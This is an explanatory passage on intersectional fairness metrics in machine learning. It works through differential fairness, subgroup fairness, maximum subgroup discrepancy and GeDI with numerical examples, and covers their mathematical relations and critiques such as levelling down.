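Differential fairness compares groups by ratio, as the p%-rule does, but it compares intersectional groups, such as non-white women and white men. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proposed it for any procedure M that gives a person with data x an outcome y. Three of the four researchers, Foulds, Islam and Pan, later computed all four metrics on latent codes. A procedure is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of intersectional groups s and s′,

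e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(x) = y | s) / P(M(x) = y | s′) ≤ e^ε

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power ε turns ε back into an ordinary ratio. When ε is 0, all groups have the same chance of every outcome. When ε is 0.69, one group can be up to twice as likely as another to get some outcome. An ε of 1.10 allows a factor of three, and an ε of 2.30 allows a factor of ten.

For a discrete code, M is the encoder and the outcomes are the code classes. The smallest ε that satisfies the definition is

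ε = max over k, s, s′ of |ln q_k(s) − ln q_k(s′)|

where ln is the natural logarithm. To compute it, take the highest and lowest group rates in each class, divide one by the other, and take the logarithm of the largest ratio. Here is the "hard-working" code again, with invented rates for all four intersectional groups:

| Code class | White women | Non-white women | White men | Non-white men | Highest ÷ lowest |
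|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard-working" | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 1.63 |
| "Not hard-working" | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1.42 |

The larger ratio is 1.63, so ε = ln 1.63 = 0.49. If four fifths of the women and of the men are white, the averages are 0.40 and 0.50, as in the original example. For gender alone, ε would be ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.22, which is the 80% threshold in logarithmic form.

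In the police raid example, ε is 0 for race alone and for gender alone but infinite for the two together, because the model accuses every black woman and no white woman. Foulds and colleagues give the option of adding a small constant to the counts, which keeps ε finite when a group has nobody in a class.

### Five requirements from intersectionality

As Foulds and colleagues recount, Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in the 1980s. It grew out of the observation that racism and sexism together harm Black women more than the sum of their separate effects. Patricia Hill Collins helped to popularise the idea in the 1990s and extended it to other overlapping injustices. From this literature, Foulds and colleagues derive five requirements for a definition of fairness:

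- It should consider several protected attributes.
- It should protect every intersection of their values, such as Black women.
- It should still protect groups defined by one attribute, such as women.
- It should protect minority groups, which discrimination often affects most.
- It should lead to the correction of systematic differences between groups, on the assumption that structural oppression causes them.

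The last requirement is the most contentious. Many fairness definitions allow groups that differ in "merit" or "risk" to have different outcomes. Foulds and colleagues reply that unfair processes often shape merit and risk. A model that predicts students' grades, for example, learns from results that poverty, racism and bullying have already affected. If the groups have roughly the same potential, equal rates are usually desirable. This position is close to the "we're all equal" view that Friedler and colleagues describe, which makes the same assumption about the groups.

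Equal rates may not be enough to satisfy intersectionality theory. In *Differential Fairness*, the journal version of this work, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023) discuss Kong's objection that parity-based definitions put too little emphasis on structural oppression and may not go far enough to correct it. They broadly agree and call parity a starting point. *Intersectionality in AI and Machine Learning for Health Care* similarly describes intersectionality as involving structural conditions and systems of power as well as overlapping identities. A low ε means that the rates are similar, but it doesn't measure those conditions.

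Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that definitions other than ε could meet the requirements, including one based on differences. They chose ratios partly for the link to the 80% rule and partly for the mathematical properties below.

### Why ε for intersections covers single attributes

An encoder's ε for race and gender together is an upper limit on its ε for race and its ε for gender. The proof needs only the fact that an average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged:

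1. Pick a code class k. Let H be the highest rate in that class for any intersectional group and L the lowest. By definition, ln(H/L) ≤ ε.
2. The rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for the intersectional groups that contain women. The weights are those groups' shares of all women, so they add up to 1.
3. The rate for women is therefore at least L and at most H. The same holds for men.
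4. Dividing one of these rates by the other gives at most H/L, so the absolute log ratio is at most ln(H/L), and hence at most ε.
5. This is true of every class, so it is true of the worst one.

The argument works for any subset of the attributes. If an encoder has an ε of 0.5 for race, gender and nationality together, its ε for race and nationality is at most 0.5. Five two-valued attributes define 242 groups, including those defined by fewer than five attributes, but an auditor only needs to check the 32 groups defined by all five to bound ε for the rest.

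The converse is false, as the police raid example shows. The theorem also doesn't cover attributes that the auditor left out. If nobody recorded disability, ε can be low for race and gender even when the rates for disabled and non-disabled women are very different.

Foulds and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an imaginary university, using numbers adapted from a medical study of kidney stones:

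| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 315 of 357 (88%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 247 of 343 (72%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | |

Within each race, the university admits gender A at a higher rate, but overall it admits gender B at a higher rate. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs here because most gender A applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rate, while most gender B applicants belong to race 1.

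The paradox does not affect the theorem. For race and gender together, the largest ratio is between the rejection rates for gender B in race 2 (25 of 80, or 31.3%) and gender A in race 1 (6 of 87, or 6.9%). This ratio is 4.53, so ε = ln 4.53 = 1.511. For gender alone ε is 0.233, and for race alone it is 0.867. Both are below 1.511, as the theorem requires.

In real data, ε can vary just as widely with the choice of attributes. On COMPAS, Islam, Keya and colleagues report an ε of 0.10 for race, 0.93 for gender and 1.32 for the two combined. When groups are defined by race alone, no group's rate is more than about 1.1 times another's, but for intersectional groups the factor is 3.7. On Adult, ε rises from 0.22 for nationality alone to 1.98 for race, gender and nationality. Two values of ε are therefore comparable only if they cover the same attributes and groups.

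### The influence of rare outcomes

The ratio of rejection rates also determines ε in Foulds and colleagues' other worked example, in which an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 10 in group 1 and 12 in group 2.

| Outcome | Group 1 | Group 2 | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
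| Hired | 30.9% | 93.3% | 3.02 | 1.107 |
| Rejected | 69.1% | 6.7% | 10.35 | 2.337 |

So ε = 2.337. As in the p%-rule example with these hiring rates, the rarer outcome has the larger ratio.

Now suppose the employer lowers the threshold to 9. It then hires 84.1% of group 1 and 99.9% of group 2, so the demographic parity gap falls from 62 percentage points to 16. But it rejects 15.9% of group 1 and only 0.13% of group 2, a ratio of about 118. This doubles ε to 4.77, even though most people in group 1 would surely prefer the new threshold.

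A single rare class can determine both ε and the p%-rule value for a whole code. If that class contains 1% of one group and 0.1% of another, and the groups' rates nearly match in every other class, ε is 2.30. A two-class encoder that assigns 90% of one group and 9% of another to the same class also has an ε of 2.30, although it separates the groups far more.

The rare class may still be the one that matters. If it stands for "high risk" and a court detains everyone in it, members of one group are ten times as likely to be detained as members of another. A reader can't tell from ε alone which situation applies, so it makes sense to also report the class and the groups that produced it.

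Published values of ε can also differ in which outcomes they cover. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) defines a version for yes-or-no predictions that counts only the positive outcome. By that version, the university's ε would be 0.30, because the highest admission rate is 1.35 times the lowest. The original definition, which also counts rejections, gives 1.51.

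### What a code can reveal about a person's group

Differential fairness takes its name from differential privacy, a standard for analysing databases without exposing the people in them. An analysis meets that standard if changing one person's record alters the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Differential fairness applies the same bound to groups instead of databases, which limits what a result reveals about a person's protected attributes. Unlike differential privacy, it doesn't require a random procedure, because its probabilities also reflect the variety of people within each group.

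The connection gives ε a meaning in terms of what someone can learn from a code. By Bayes' rule, for a person in class k,

P(s | k) / P(s′ | k) = [q_k(s) / q_k(s′)] × [P(s) / P(s′)]

The second factor on the right is the odds that the person belongs to group s rather than s′ before anyone sees the code. The first factor, the ratio of code rates, lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so seeing the code can multiply or divide those odds by at most e^ε.

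In the "hard-working" example, suppose that 40% of the population are white men and 10% are non-white women. Before anyone sees the code, the odds that a person is a white man rather than a non-white woman are 4 to 1. Learning that the person is in the "hard-working" class raises the odds to 6.5 to 1, and learning that they are in the other class lowers them to 2.8 to 1. Differential fairness limits how much the code can change these odds. With ε = 0 they would stay at 4 to 1, so "white man" would still be a much better guess than "non-white woman".

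This reading also explains the lenient employer's high ε. If the two groups are the same size, group 1 makes up 91% of rejected applicants at the original threshold and 99% at the lower one, where a rejection almost identifies the applicant's group.

The guarantee applies only if the other party sees nothing but the code. Islam, Keya and colleagues give the example of a judge who receives a risk score but also knows the defendant and the case. We can then infer little from the limit on the score about what the judge knows or decides.

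### A limit on differences in benefit

ε also limits how much more one group can gain from a code than another. Let u(k) be the benefit of being in class k, which must not be negative. Since q_k(s) ≤ e^ε q_k(s′) in every class, multiplying by u(k) and adding up the classes gives

Σ_k q_k(s) u(k) ≤ e^ε Σ_k q_k(s′) u(k)

The average benefit in one group is thus at most e^ε times that in any other, no matter how much benefit each class brings. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, a loan procedure with ε = ln 3 could give white men three times the average benefit it gives white women.

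The true difference is often smaller. In the hospital example, one group's rates for short, medium and long stays are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other's are 20%, 30% and 50%. The largest ratio is 2.5, so ε is 0.92. If the hospital plans 1, 3 and 8 hours of nursing for the three classes, the groups get 3.0 and 5.1 hours on average, which differ by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.5.

The same inequality holds for losses. In the test-score example, if being hired is worth 1 and being rejected 0, group 2's average benefit is three times group 1's. If being rejected is a loss of 1 and being hired a loss of 0, group 1's average loss is more than ten times group 2's. The inequality does not work for a scale that mixes gains and losses, because the averages can then be zero or have opposite signs. It also assumes that an outcome is worth the same to everyone who receives it, whereas a rejection may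 hurt a poor applicant more than a rich one.

### Should the number of people affected count?

Foulds and colleagues describe a hypothetical procedure that gives a favourable outcome to 80% of a majority group and 10% of a minority. The ratio of these rates is 8, so ε is ln 8, or about 2.08, whether the minority makes up 1% of the population or 40%. They consider this independence from group size a strength, because a definition that discounts small groups would not meet their requirement to protect minorities.

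*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) supports identical standards for every group by appealing to a principle it calls minimal justice, which holds that worse-off groups should count for at least as much as others. An identical standard meets this principle, and ε-DF sets one by applying the same limit to every pair of groups. A group that is small in a dataset may also contain many people in the population.

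Group size still matters when deciding which problem to fix first, but ε does not account for it. ε depends only on the most extreme pair of groups in the worst class, so an encoder could become fairer to every other group without changing ε. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a measure by Molina and Loiseau that adds a second number, the share of the population for whom unfairness exceeds ε. Reporting that share alongside ε would preserve the equal standard and show how widespread the problem is.

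### Levelling down

ε compares groups only with each other, so it can fall because everyone is treated worse. Suppose that a bank's encoder assigns 60% of one group and 40% of another to a "creditworthy" class. A new encoder assigns 20% and 18%. ε falls from 0.41 to 0.11, yet both groups have lost. This is called levelling down. The demographic parity gap would also improve, from 0.20 to 0.02, and the p%-rule value from 67 to 90.

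In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) direct the objection at differential fairness. They apply ε to measures of performance, such as true positive rates, following Morina and colleagues' extension of the metric. In their example, one model has a true positive rate of 0.50 for its worst-off group and 0.60 for its best-off group, while another has 0.65 and 0.95. The first model has the lower ε, 0.18 against 0.38, although the second is better for both groups. They add that when there are many intersectional groups, the best-off and worst-off groups may contain so few people that harm to them barely affects overall accuracy.

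To see whether this happens in practice, they trained models on four datasets of images and text, using four fairness methods and an unconstrained model for comparison. These are their results for CelebA, a set of photographs in which the model has to detect smiles, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Lowest false positive rate | Highest false positive rate | Balanced accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
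| Unconstrained | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.36 ± 0.06 |
| Adversarial | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| FairGrad | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.34 ± 0.03 |
| INLP | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.32 ± 0.03 |
| Fair MixUp | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |

The clearest case is FairGrad, which made more errors for both the best-off and the worst-off group. Its ε still fell slightly, though by less than the variation between runs. Maheshwari and colleagues calculate ε from the share of non-smiling faces that the model classifies correctly. If they also counted the errors, as worst-class reporting would, ε would fall much more, from about 1.50 to 1.02 on these average rates.

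The other cases are weaker. Maheshwari and colleagues count a method as levelling down if it leaves either the best-off or the worst-off group worse off than the unconstrained model does. INLP qualifies because its lowest error rate rose from 0.08 to 0.09, even though the worst-off group improved. The adversarial method lowered ε while helping both groups. ε also sometimes rises when both groups do worse. On a dataset of text about anxiety, FairGrad raised the lowest error rate from 0.27 to 0.33 and the highest from 0.50 to 0.59, and ε rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

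### An alternative metric and its flaw

Maheshwari and colleagues propose α-intersectional fairness, which combines relative and absolute performance. If b is the performance for the best-off group and w for the worst-off, with 1 as perfect, they compute

IF_α = α(1 − w) + (1 − α)(1 − b)/(1 − w)

Lower values are meant to indicate greater fairness. The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and the suggested value is 0.5 unless the application favours another. The first term penalises poor performance for the worst-off group, which ε does not.

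As printed, the formula rewards inequality. Its second term equals 1, its highest and worst value, when the groups perform equally well (b = w). At α = 0.5, a model that is right 90% of the time for both groups scores 0.55. If it becomes perfect for one group and stays the same for the other, its score improves to 0.05. Subtracting the second term from 1 would fix this, and a worked comparison in the paper appears to assume that version, but the published results match the printed formula. The IF_α scores are therefore poor evidence about which method is fairer, but the error rates for the best-off and worst-off groups do not depend on the formula.

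### How defenders of ε-DF can reply

Levelling down is a real risk, whatever the merits of IF_α. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that threshold optimisation, a fairness method, cut accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off intersectional group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that a system Meta adopted under a legal settlement improved the agreed fairness measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

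Defenders can answer that ε measures inequality, not a model's overall quality, and should be reported with other numbers. Reporting the rates or accuracy for each group would immediately show the problem with the bank's new encoder. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests the stricter remedy of combining equality with a baseline for each group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues at length against levelling down, but concludes that enforcing fairness need not cause it. The paper attributes levelling down to the habit of choosing methods for mathematical convenience.

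Replacing ε with another measure and equalising that instead could still leave every group worse off. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers the share of each group above some minimum standard, and points out that enforcing equal shares could lower the share in every group.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down from losses to a better-off group that are unavoidable because the number of places is fixed. If a hospital has 100 beds, giving more to one group means giving fewer to another, but each bed still benefits someone.

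A code such as "hard-working" or an unnamed cluster may have no agreed favourable class, so it is unclear what being worse off would mean. The nearest equivalent is a loss of information, and reporting Zemel and colleagues' reconstruction loss next to ε would show it.

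## What does subgroup fairness measure?

Subgroup fairness covers intersectional groups, as differential fairness does, but it measures differences between rates and gives larger groups more weight. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for yes-or-no decisions. The title borrows the term for drawing electoral districts to favour one side. The paper calls a model gerrymandered if its rates match across every group that someone checks but differ across combinations of those groups, as in the police raid example. The paper's example is a classifier that accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

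A milder version is easier to overlook. Here are invented rates for the "hard-working" class, with each of the four intersectional groups making up a quarter of the population:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Non-white | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For race and gender separately, the demographic parity gap is 0 and the p%-rule value is 100. Differential fairness and subgroup fairness both detect the disparity, with ε = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 and γ = 0.025, respectively.

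### How to compute γ

To compute γ, take a group's distance from the population's rate and multiply it by the group's share of the population. The largest result is γ:

γ = max over g, k of P(g) × |q_k(g) − q_k|

Here P(g) is the share of people in group g, and q_k is the share of the whole population in class k. In the gerrymandered code, each group's rate differs by 0.10 from the population's rate of 0.50, so γ = 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025.

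Kearns and colleagues define subgroup fairness for a single favourable decision. Islam and colleagues extend it to codes by treating membership of each class as a separate yes-or-no outcome and reporting the value for the worst class. With two classes, both classes give the same value, because a group that is 10 points above average in one is 10 points below average in the other.

Values of γ look small partly because γ cannot exceed 0.25. It reaches this maximum when one group makes up half the population and a class contains exactly that group.

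The earlier "hard-working" code, where four fifths of women and of men are white, shows how the weighting works. Its population rate is 0.45.

| Group | Share | Rate | Distance from 0.45 | Share × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 40% | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| Non-white women | 10% | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| White men | 40% | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.028 |
| Non-white men | 10% | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
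| Women | 50% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Men | 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| White people | 80% | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Non-white people | 20% | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.016 |

White men determine γ, which is 0.028. Out of 1,000 people, 400 are white men, and the encoder puts 208 of them in the "hard-working" class. At the average rate for the whole population, it would put 180 there. γ measures the 28 extra men as a share of the population, which is 2.8%. Non-white women are much further from the average, but there are only a quarter as many of them, so their value is less than half as large.

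A group always has the same subgroup fairness value as everyone outside it, because any shortfall on one side is an equal surplus on the other. Women and men therefore have the same value, as do white and non-white people.

### Which groups count?

Kearns and colleagues leave the choice of groups open. The simplest choice is every group defined by one or more attribute values, such as women, non-white people and non-white women. Kearns and colleagues note that Facebook's hate-speech policy worked this way, so it protected black women as a separate group.

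Linear threshold functions define a richer collection of subgroups. Each function gives every protected attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values for each person, and includes everyone whose total passes a threshold. There are infinitely many such functions, and they can handle numeric attributes such as age or income.

The collection of groups can't include every possible set of people, or almost any encoder would fail. An auditor could name "the people in class 1" as a group, and 100% of that group would be in class 1. Kearns and colleagues therefore define groups only by protected attributes. They also limit the collection's flexibility, which they measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of people that the collection can divide in every possible way.

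γ depends on this choice. If the collection for the gerrymandered code also included "white women or non-white men", that group would make up half the population and have a rate of 0.60. γ would double to 0.05. Adding groups to the collection can raise γ but never lower it.

Replacing groups with smaller ones can lower γ, however. Suppose 40% of women and 50% of men are in a class, whatever their race, and all four intersectional groups are the same size. For gender alone, γ is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. For the four intersectional groups alone, the distances are the same but the shares are half as large, so γ falls to 0.0125. Foulds and colleagues found the same effect in the COMPAS data, where γ was 0.066 for gender but 0.060 for race and gender combined. Adding an attribute cannot lower ε in this way. An auditor who uses γ has to keep the single-attribute groups in the collection, as in the table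 above.

### Auditing as a search for the worst group

An audit for subgroup fairness searches for the group with the largest value. Kearns and colleagues' auditor uses people's protected attributes and the model's decisions, and doesn't need the other data the model used. The audit either finds the model fair or identifies a specific group that shows it is unfair.

Islam and colleagues study codes with two or three protected attributes, so an auditor can check every combination. The number of groups grows from 26 with three binary attributes to about 3.5 billion with twenty, so listing them soon becomes impractical.

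Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to predicting a person's class from their protected attributes. Suppose someone guesses that the "hard-working" class in the gerrymandered code contains all white women and nobody else. The guess is right for 60% of white women, 60% of non-white women, 60% of white men and 40% of non-white men, or 55% of people overall. When a class contains half the population, a group with value γ always allows a guess that is right 50% + 2γ of the time. Conversely, a rule that predicts the class well picks out a group with a large γ. Finding the best rule in a collection, without assuming that any of them fits perfectly, is called agnostic learning.

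This equivalence means that auditing is as hard as agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some populations no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time, even for subgroups defined by simple combinations of attributes or by linear threshold functions.

But the hardest cases may be rare in practice, and methods such as logistic regression often predict well, although they come with no guarantee. An auditor can train one to predict the code class from protected attributes and then examine the group it picks out. Anyone can verify a high γ for that group, but a low γ doesn't rule out a worse group.

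Kearns and colleagues tested this approach by predicting which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. They used a version of γ that compares false positive rates and so needs true outcomes. The 18 protected attributes included the communities' racial make-up and the average income of each racial group. Training was a game in which a learner chose a classifier, an auditor looked for the group with the largest violation, and a penalty for that group was added to the learner's objective for the next choice. After thousands of rounds, the classifiers ranged from 21% error with no unfairness that the auditor could find to 12% error with a γ of 0.025. Predicting low crime everywhere would give 30% error.

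Gerrymandering may happen even when nobody intends it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on four datasets to equalise false positive rates across single-attribute groups. The classifiers often still violated subgroup fairness when audited. However, the datasets had only 396 to 2,053 records, and the audits used the training records, so some of the worst violations could be due to chance.

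### Why weight groups by size?

The weight P(g) reduces the effect of sampling error in small groups. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 people includes only ten from some group, whose true rate is 0.50. The observed rate among those ten will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, so a search through many small groups is likely to find some with extreme rates by chance. Multiplying by the group's share of the dataset, 0.001, shrinks the error from 0.16 to 0.00016.

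With this weight, Kearns and colleagues can prove that a large enough dataset gives accurate values for every group in the collection at once, however small some groups are. Foulds and colleagues prove a similar result for the rates behind ε, but the accuracy of those rates depends on the number of people in each group, so an auditor who uses ε needs enough data on every group.

Weighting by group size means that a small group can hardly fail the test. A group's rate can't differ from the average by more than 1, so its weighted difference can't exceed its share of the population. If an auditor accepts any γ up to 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population will always pass, even if a class contains all of its members and nobody else.

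By Foulds and colleagues' standard, subgroup fairness therefore fails to protect minorities. In their example of a procedure that favours 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority, ε is 2.08 whatever the minority's size. If the minority's share is m, the population's rate is 0.8 − 0.7m. The minority is 0.7(1 − m) below that, so γ = 0.7m(1 − m):

| Minority's share | γ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 2.08 |
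| 5% | 0.033 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 2.08 |
| 25% | 0.131 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 2.08 |

With a 1% minority, this procedure has a lower γ than the gerrymandered code, in which the rates are only 60% and 40%.

Foulds and colleagues also measured how evenly each metric's values are spread across the population, using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality that is 0 when all values are equal. On Adult and COMPAS, the coefficient was between 0.10 and 0.15 for ε and between 0.26 and 0.38 for γ. The higher coefficients for γ add little to the objection, since we would expect multiplying by group size to make the values less even.

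On the other hand, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a very small group may provide no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity looks. For example, if half the population is in a class, there is a 6% chance that four random people will all be in it, so that result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. An unweighted metric could still flag a disparity in that group of four.

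The statistical argument weakens, however, as datasets grow. If a company has ten million customers, a group with a 1% share has 100,000 members, enough to measure their rate very precisely. γ still multiplies their disadvantage by 0.01. Defending the weight then requires arguing that harm to more people matters more. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that a utilitarian who cares about total welfare could take this view, and they don't dismiss subgroup fairness as invalid. They also mention that one could drop the weight and keep the rest of the definition, but would then lose Kearns and colleagues' guarantee.

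### Searching for the worst group with a solver

Heuristic audits can miss the worst group. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a measure, MSD, that finds the group whose share differs most between two populations, such as the people inside and outside a code class. In the gerrymandered code, white women are 30% of the "hard-working" class and 20% of everyone else, so MSD is 0.10.

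The amount of data needed to estimate MSD provably grows only in proportion to the number of protected attributes, while for total variation distance it can grow exponentially. The guarantee is still loose at ordinary sample sizes. With three binary attributes and 10,000 people in each population, the true MSD could exceed the measured one by up to 0.088 at 90% confidence.

Mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems that include yes-or-no choices, can find the worst group. Here the choices are which attribute values to include in the group's description. The solver can rule out many groups without checking them individually, and when it finishes it has proved that no worse group exists in the data. On US census data with up to 14 protected attributes and more than five billion possible groups, it nearly always finished within ten minutes. The search skipped groups with fewer than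 ten people in the sample. The Python toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) includes the method and a test for checking a particular group against a chosen tolerance.

The link to γ came a year later. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, prove that a group's discrepancy equals its γ value divided by q_k(1 − q_k). This divisor is the same for every group, so both measures pick the same worst group within a class. They can still disagree about which class is worst, because the divisor is small for rare classes. Here is an invented code for two groups of equal size:

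| Code class | Group 1 | Group 2 | γ | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.020 | 0.08 |
| B | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| C | 43.2% | 52.8% | 0.024 | 0.10 |

With worst-class reporting, γ would come from class C and MSD from class B.

Němeček and colleagues also compared their solver with GerryFair, Kearns and colleagues' software, on five census datasets. When both searched for groups defined by linear thresholds, the solver consistently found groups with notably higher unfairness than GerryFair did. GerryFair might therefore pass a classifier that exceeds the unfairness limit.

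Němeček and colleagues prefer simple combinations of attributes for their own audits because people can understand them. In data on travel times, the worst combination was "white women", whereas the linear version was a formula with 18 coefficients. However, an auditor has to divide attributes such as age into bins, and the choice of bins can affect which group comes out worst.

Němeček and colleagues also used the solver to train classifiers, adding a constraint only when it found a group over the limit. They never needed more than 47 constraints, although some datasets had millions of possible groups. Accuracy fell only modestly. On new data, the classifiers sometimes exceeded the limit, mostly by less than half.

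### Replacing the list of groups with a neural network

In *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*, Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) measure fairness without a list of groups. They train a neural network to turn each person's protected attributes into a single number that correlates as strongly as possible with the model's decisions. The "latent space" in the title is this number, not a representation being tested for fairness. Their metric, intersectional GeDI, is the covariance between the number and the decisions, divided by the number's standard deviation. The metric can use continuous attributes such as age and income without binning them, and the network can apply what it learns about one group to similar groups that have little data.

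Giuliani and Lombardi criticise γ for neglecting small groups, which are often the most marginalised. GeDI reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For two groups, GeDI equals the difference in rates multiplied by √(m(1 − m)); γ uses m(1 − m) instead. In Foulds and colleagues' example, as the minority grows from 1% to 50% of the population, GeDI rises fivefold, from 0.07 to 0.35, while γ rises 25-fold.

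Giuliani and Lombardi compared the metrics by training classifiers with one metric at a time limited to 20% of its value in the original data. On COMPAS, limiting GeDI reduced γ to 20% and ε to 34% on people not used in training. Limiting γ left ε at 70%, and limiting ε left γ at 82%. GeDI also did well on Adult and on law-school data.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Giuliani and Lombardi's version of ε counts only the positive outcome, so the result may not carry over to a code, where every class counts. The classifiers with the GeDI limit also had slightly higher prediction loss than the others on all three datasets, which suggests 20% may be a stricter limit for GeDI than for the other metrics. Training on Adult took longer, at about 430 seconds compared with 190. The network scores each person instead of naming a group, so an auditor would need a further step to find who is worst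 affected.

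## How are the four metrics related mathematically?

All four metrics are computed from the same code rates, so the value of one often limits the values of the others. A small ε in differential fairness keeps the other three metrics close to parity, but good values of those three don't guarantee a small ε.

At exact parity, the metrics differ only in which groups they compare. For any one attribute, δ is 0 exactly when the p%-rule value is 100, because both mean that the attribute's groups have equal rates in every class. If γ covers every intersectional group, ε is 0 exactly when γ is 0. Parity between intersectional groups implies parity for each attribute, but the gerrymandered code shows that the reverse is false.

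When parity does not hold, the metrics also differ in how they measure the size of a disparity. Most of the relations below follow from the definitions by elementary algebra and are not taken from the literature. Published versions are named where they exist.

### Converting between ε and the p%-rule

Both ε and the p%-rule value depend on the smallest ratio of code rates between two groups in any class. If r is that ratio, the p%-rule value is 100 × r and ε is −ln r. For the same groups and classes, therefore,

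ε = −ln(p/100), or equivalently p = 100 × e^(−ε)

A p%-rule value of 80 corresponds to a differential fairness ε of 0.223, and a value of 0 to an infinite ε. Foulds and colleagues give the 80% case and note that the legal rule counts only the favourable outcome.

Researchers usually compute the p%-rule for one attribute at a time and ε for intersections, so the groups differ. Since ε for intersections is an upper limit on ε for each attribute, every attribute's p%-rule value is at least 100 × e^(−ε). If ε is 0.223 for race and gender together, the p%-rule values for race and gender are each at least 80. But the p%-rule values for single attributes put no upper limit on ε for intersections. In the police raid example, both p%-rule values are 100 and ε is infinite.

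One can also compute the p%-rule for intersections. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) takes the lowest ratio of favourable-decision rates between any two intersectional subgroups. Applying the same calculation to every class of a code would give the same information as ε on a different scale.

### γ as a scaled-down gap

Subgroup fairness compares a group with the whole population, which includes the group itself. Suppose a group makes up a share π of the population and has rate a in some class, and everyone else has rate b.

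1. The population's rate is πa + (1 − π)b.
2. Subtracting this from a leaves (1 − π)(a − b).
3. Multiplying by the group's share gives π(1 − π)(a − b).

A group's γ value is π(1 − π) times the absolute gap between the group and everyone else, where π is the group's share of the population. The factor π(1 − π) reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the group is half the population, so γ can never exceed a quarter of the largest such gap. The factor is 0.09 for a group that makes up 10% of the population and about 0.01 for one that makes up 1%.

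This quantity is the covariance between belonging to the group and belonging to the class. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) derive the same form for the outputs of a classifier in *FairSplit*. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) proves that dividing the covariance by π(1 − π) recovers the gap.

A given γ allows larger differences in rates between small groups than between large ones. An inequality in *FairSplit* implies that the rates of two groups with shares π and π′ can differ by at most γ/π + γ/π′. In the version of COMPAS that Shkabrii and colleagues use, men over 25 make up 58.8% of defendants, younger men 21.7%, women over 25 14.6% and younger women 5.0%. If γ is 0.01, the rates of the two groups of men can differ by up to about 6 percentage points, and those of the two groups of women by up to about 27.

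### What a small ε guarantees

ε limits ratios, but it also limits differences. Take any class and any two groups, and let b be the higher rate and a the lower.

1. By definition, b ≤ e^ε × a. Subtracting a from both sides gives b − a ≤ (e^ε − 1) × a.
2. The same limit on ratios applies to each of the other classes, and so to all of them added together: 1 − a ≤ e^ε × (1 − b). Subtracting 1 − b from both sides gives b − a ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − b).
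3. Adding the two results gives 2(b − a) ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − (b − a)).
4. Solving for the gap gives b − a ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

At the 80% level, e^ε is 1.25, so the gap can be at most 0.25/2.25 = 1/9, or about 0.111. Rates of 5/9 and 4/9 have a ratio of exactly 80% and a gap of exactly 1/9, so no tighter limit is possible.

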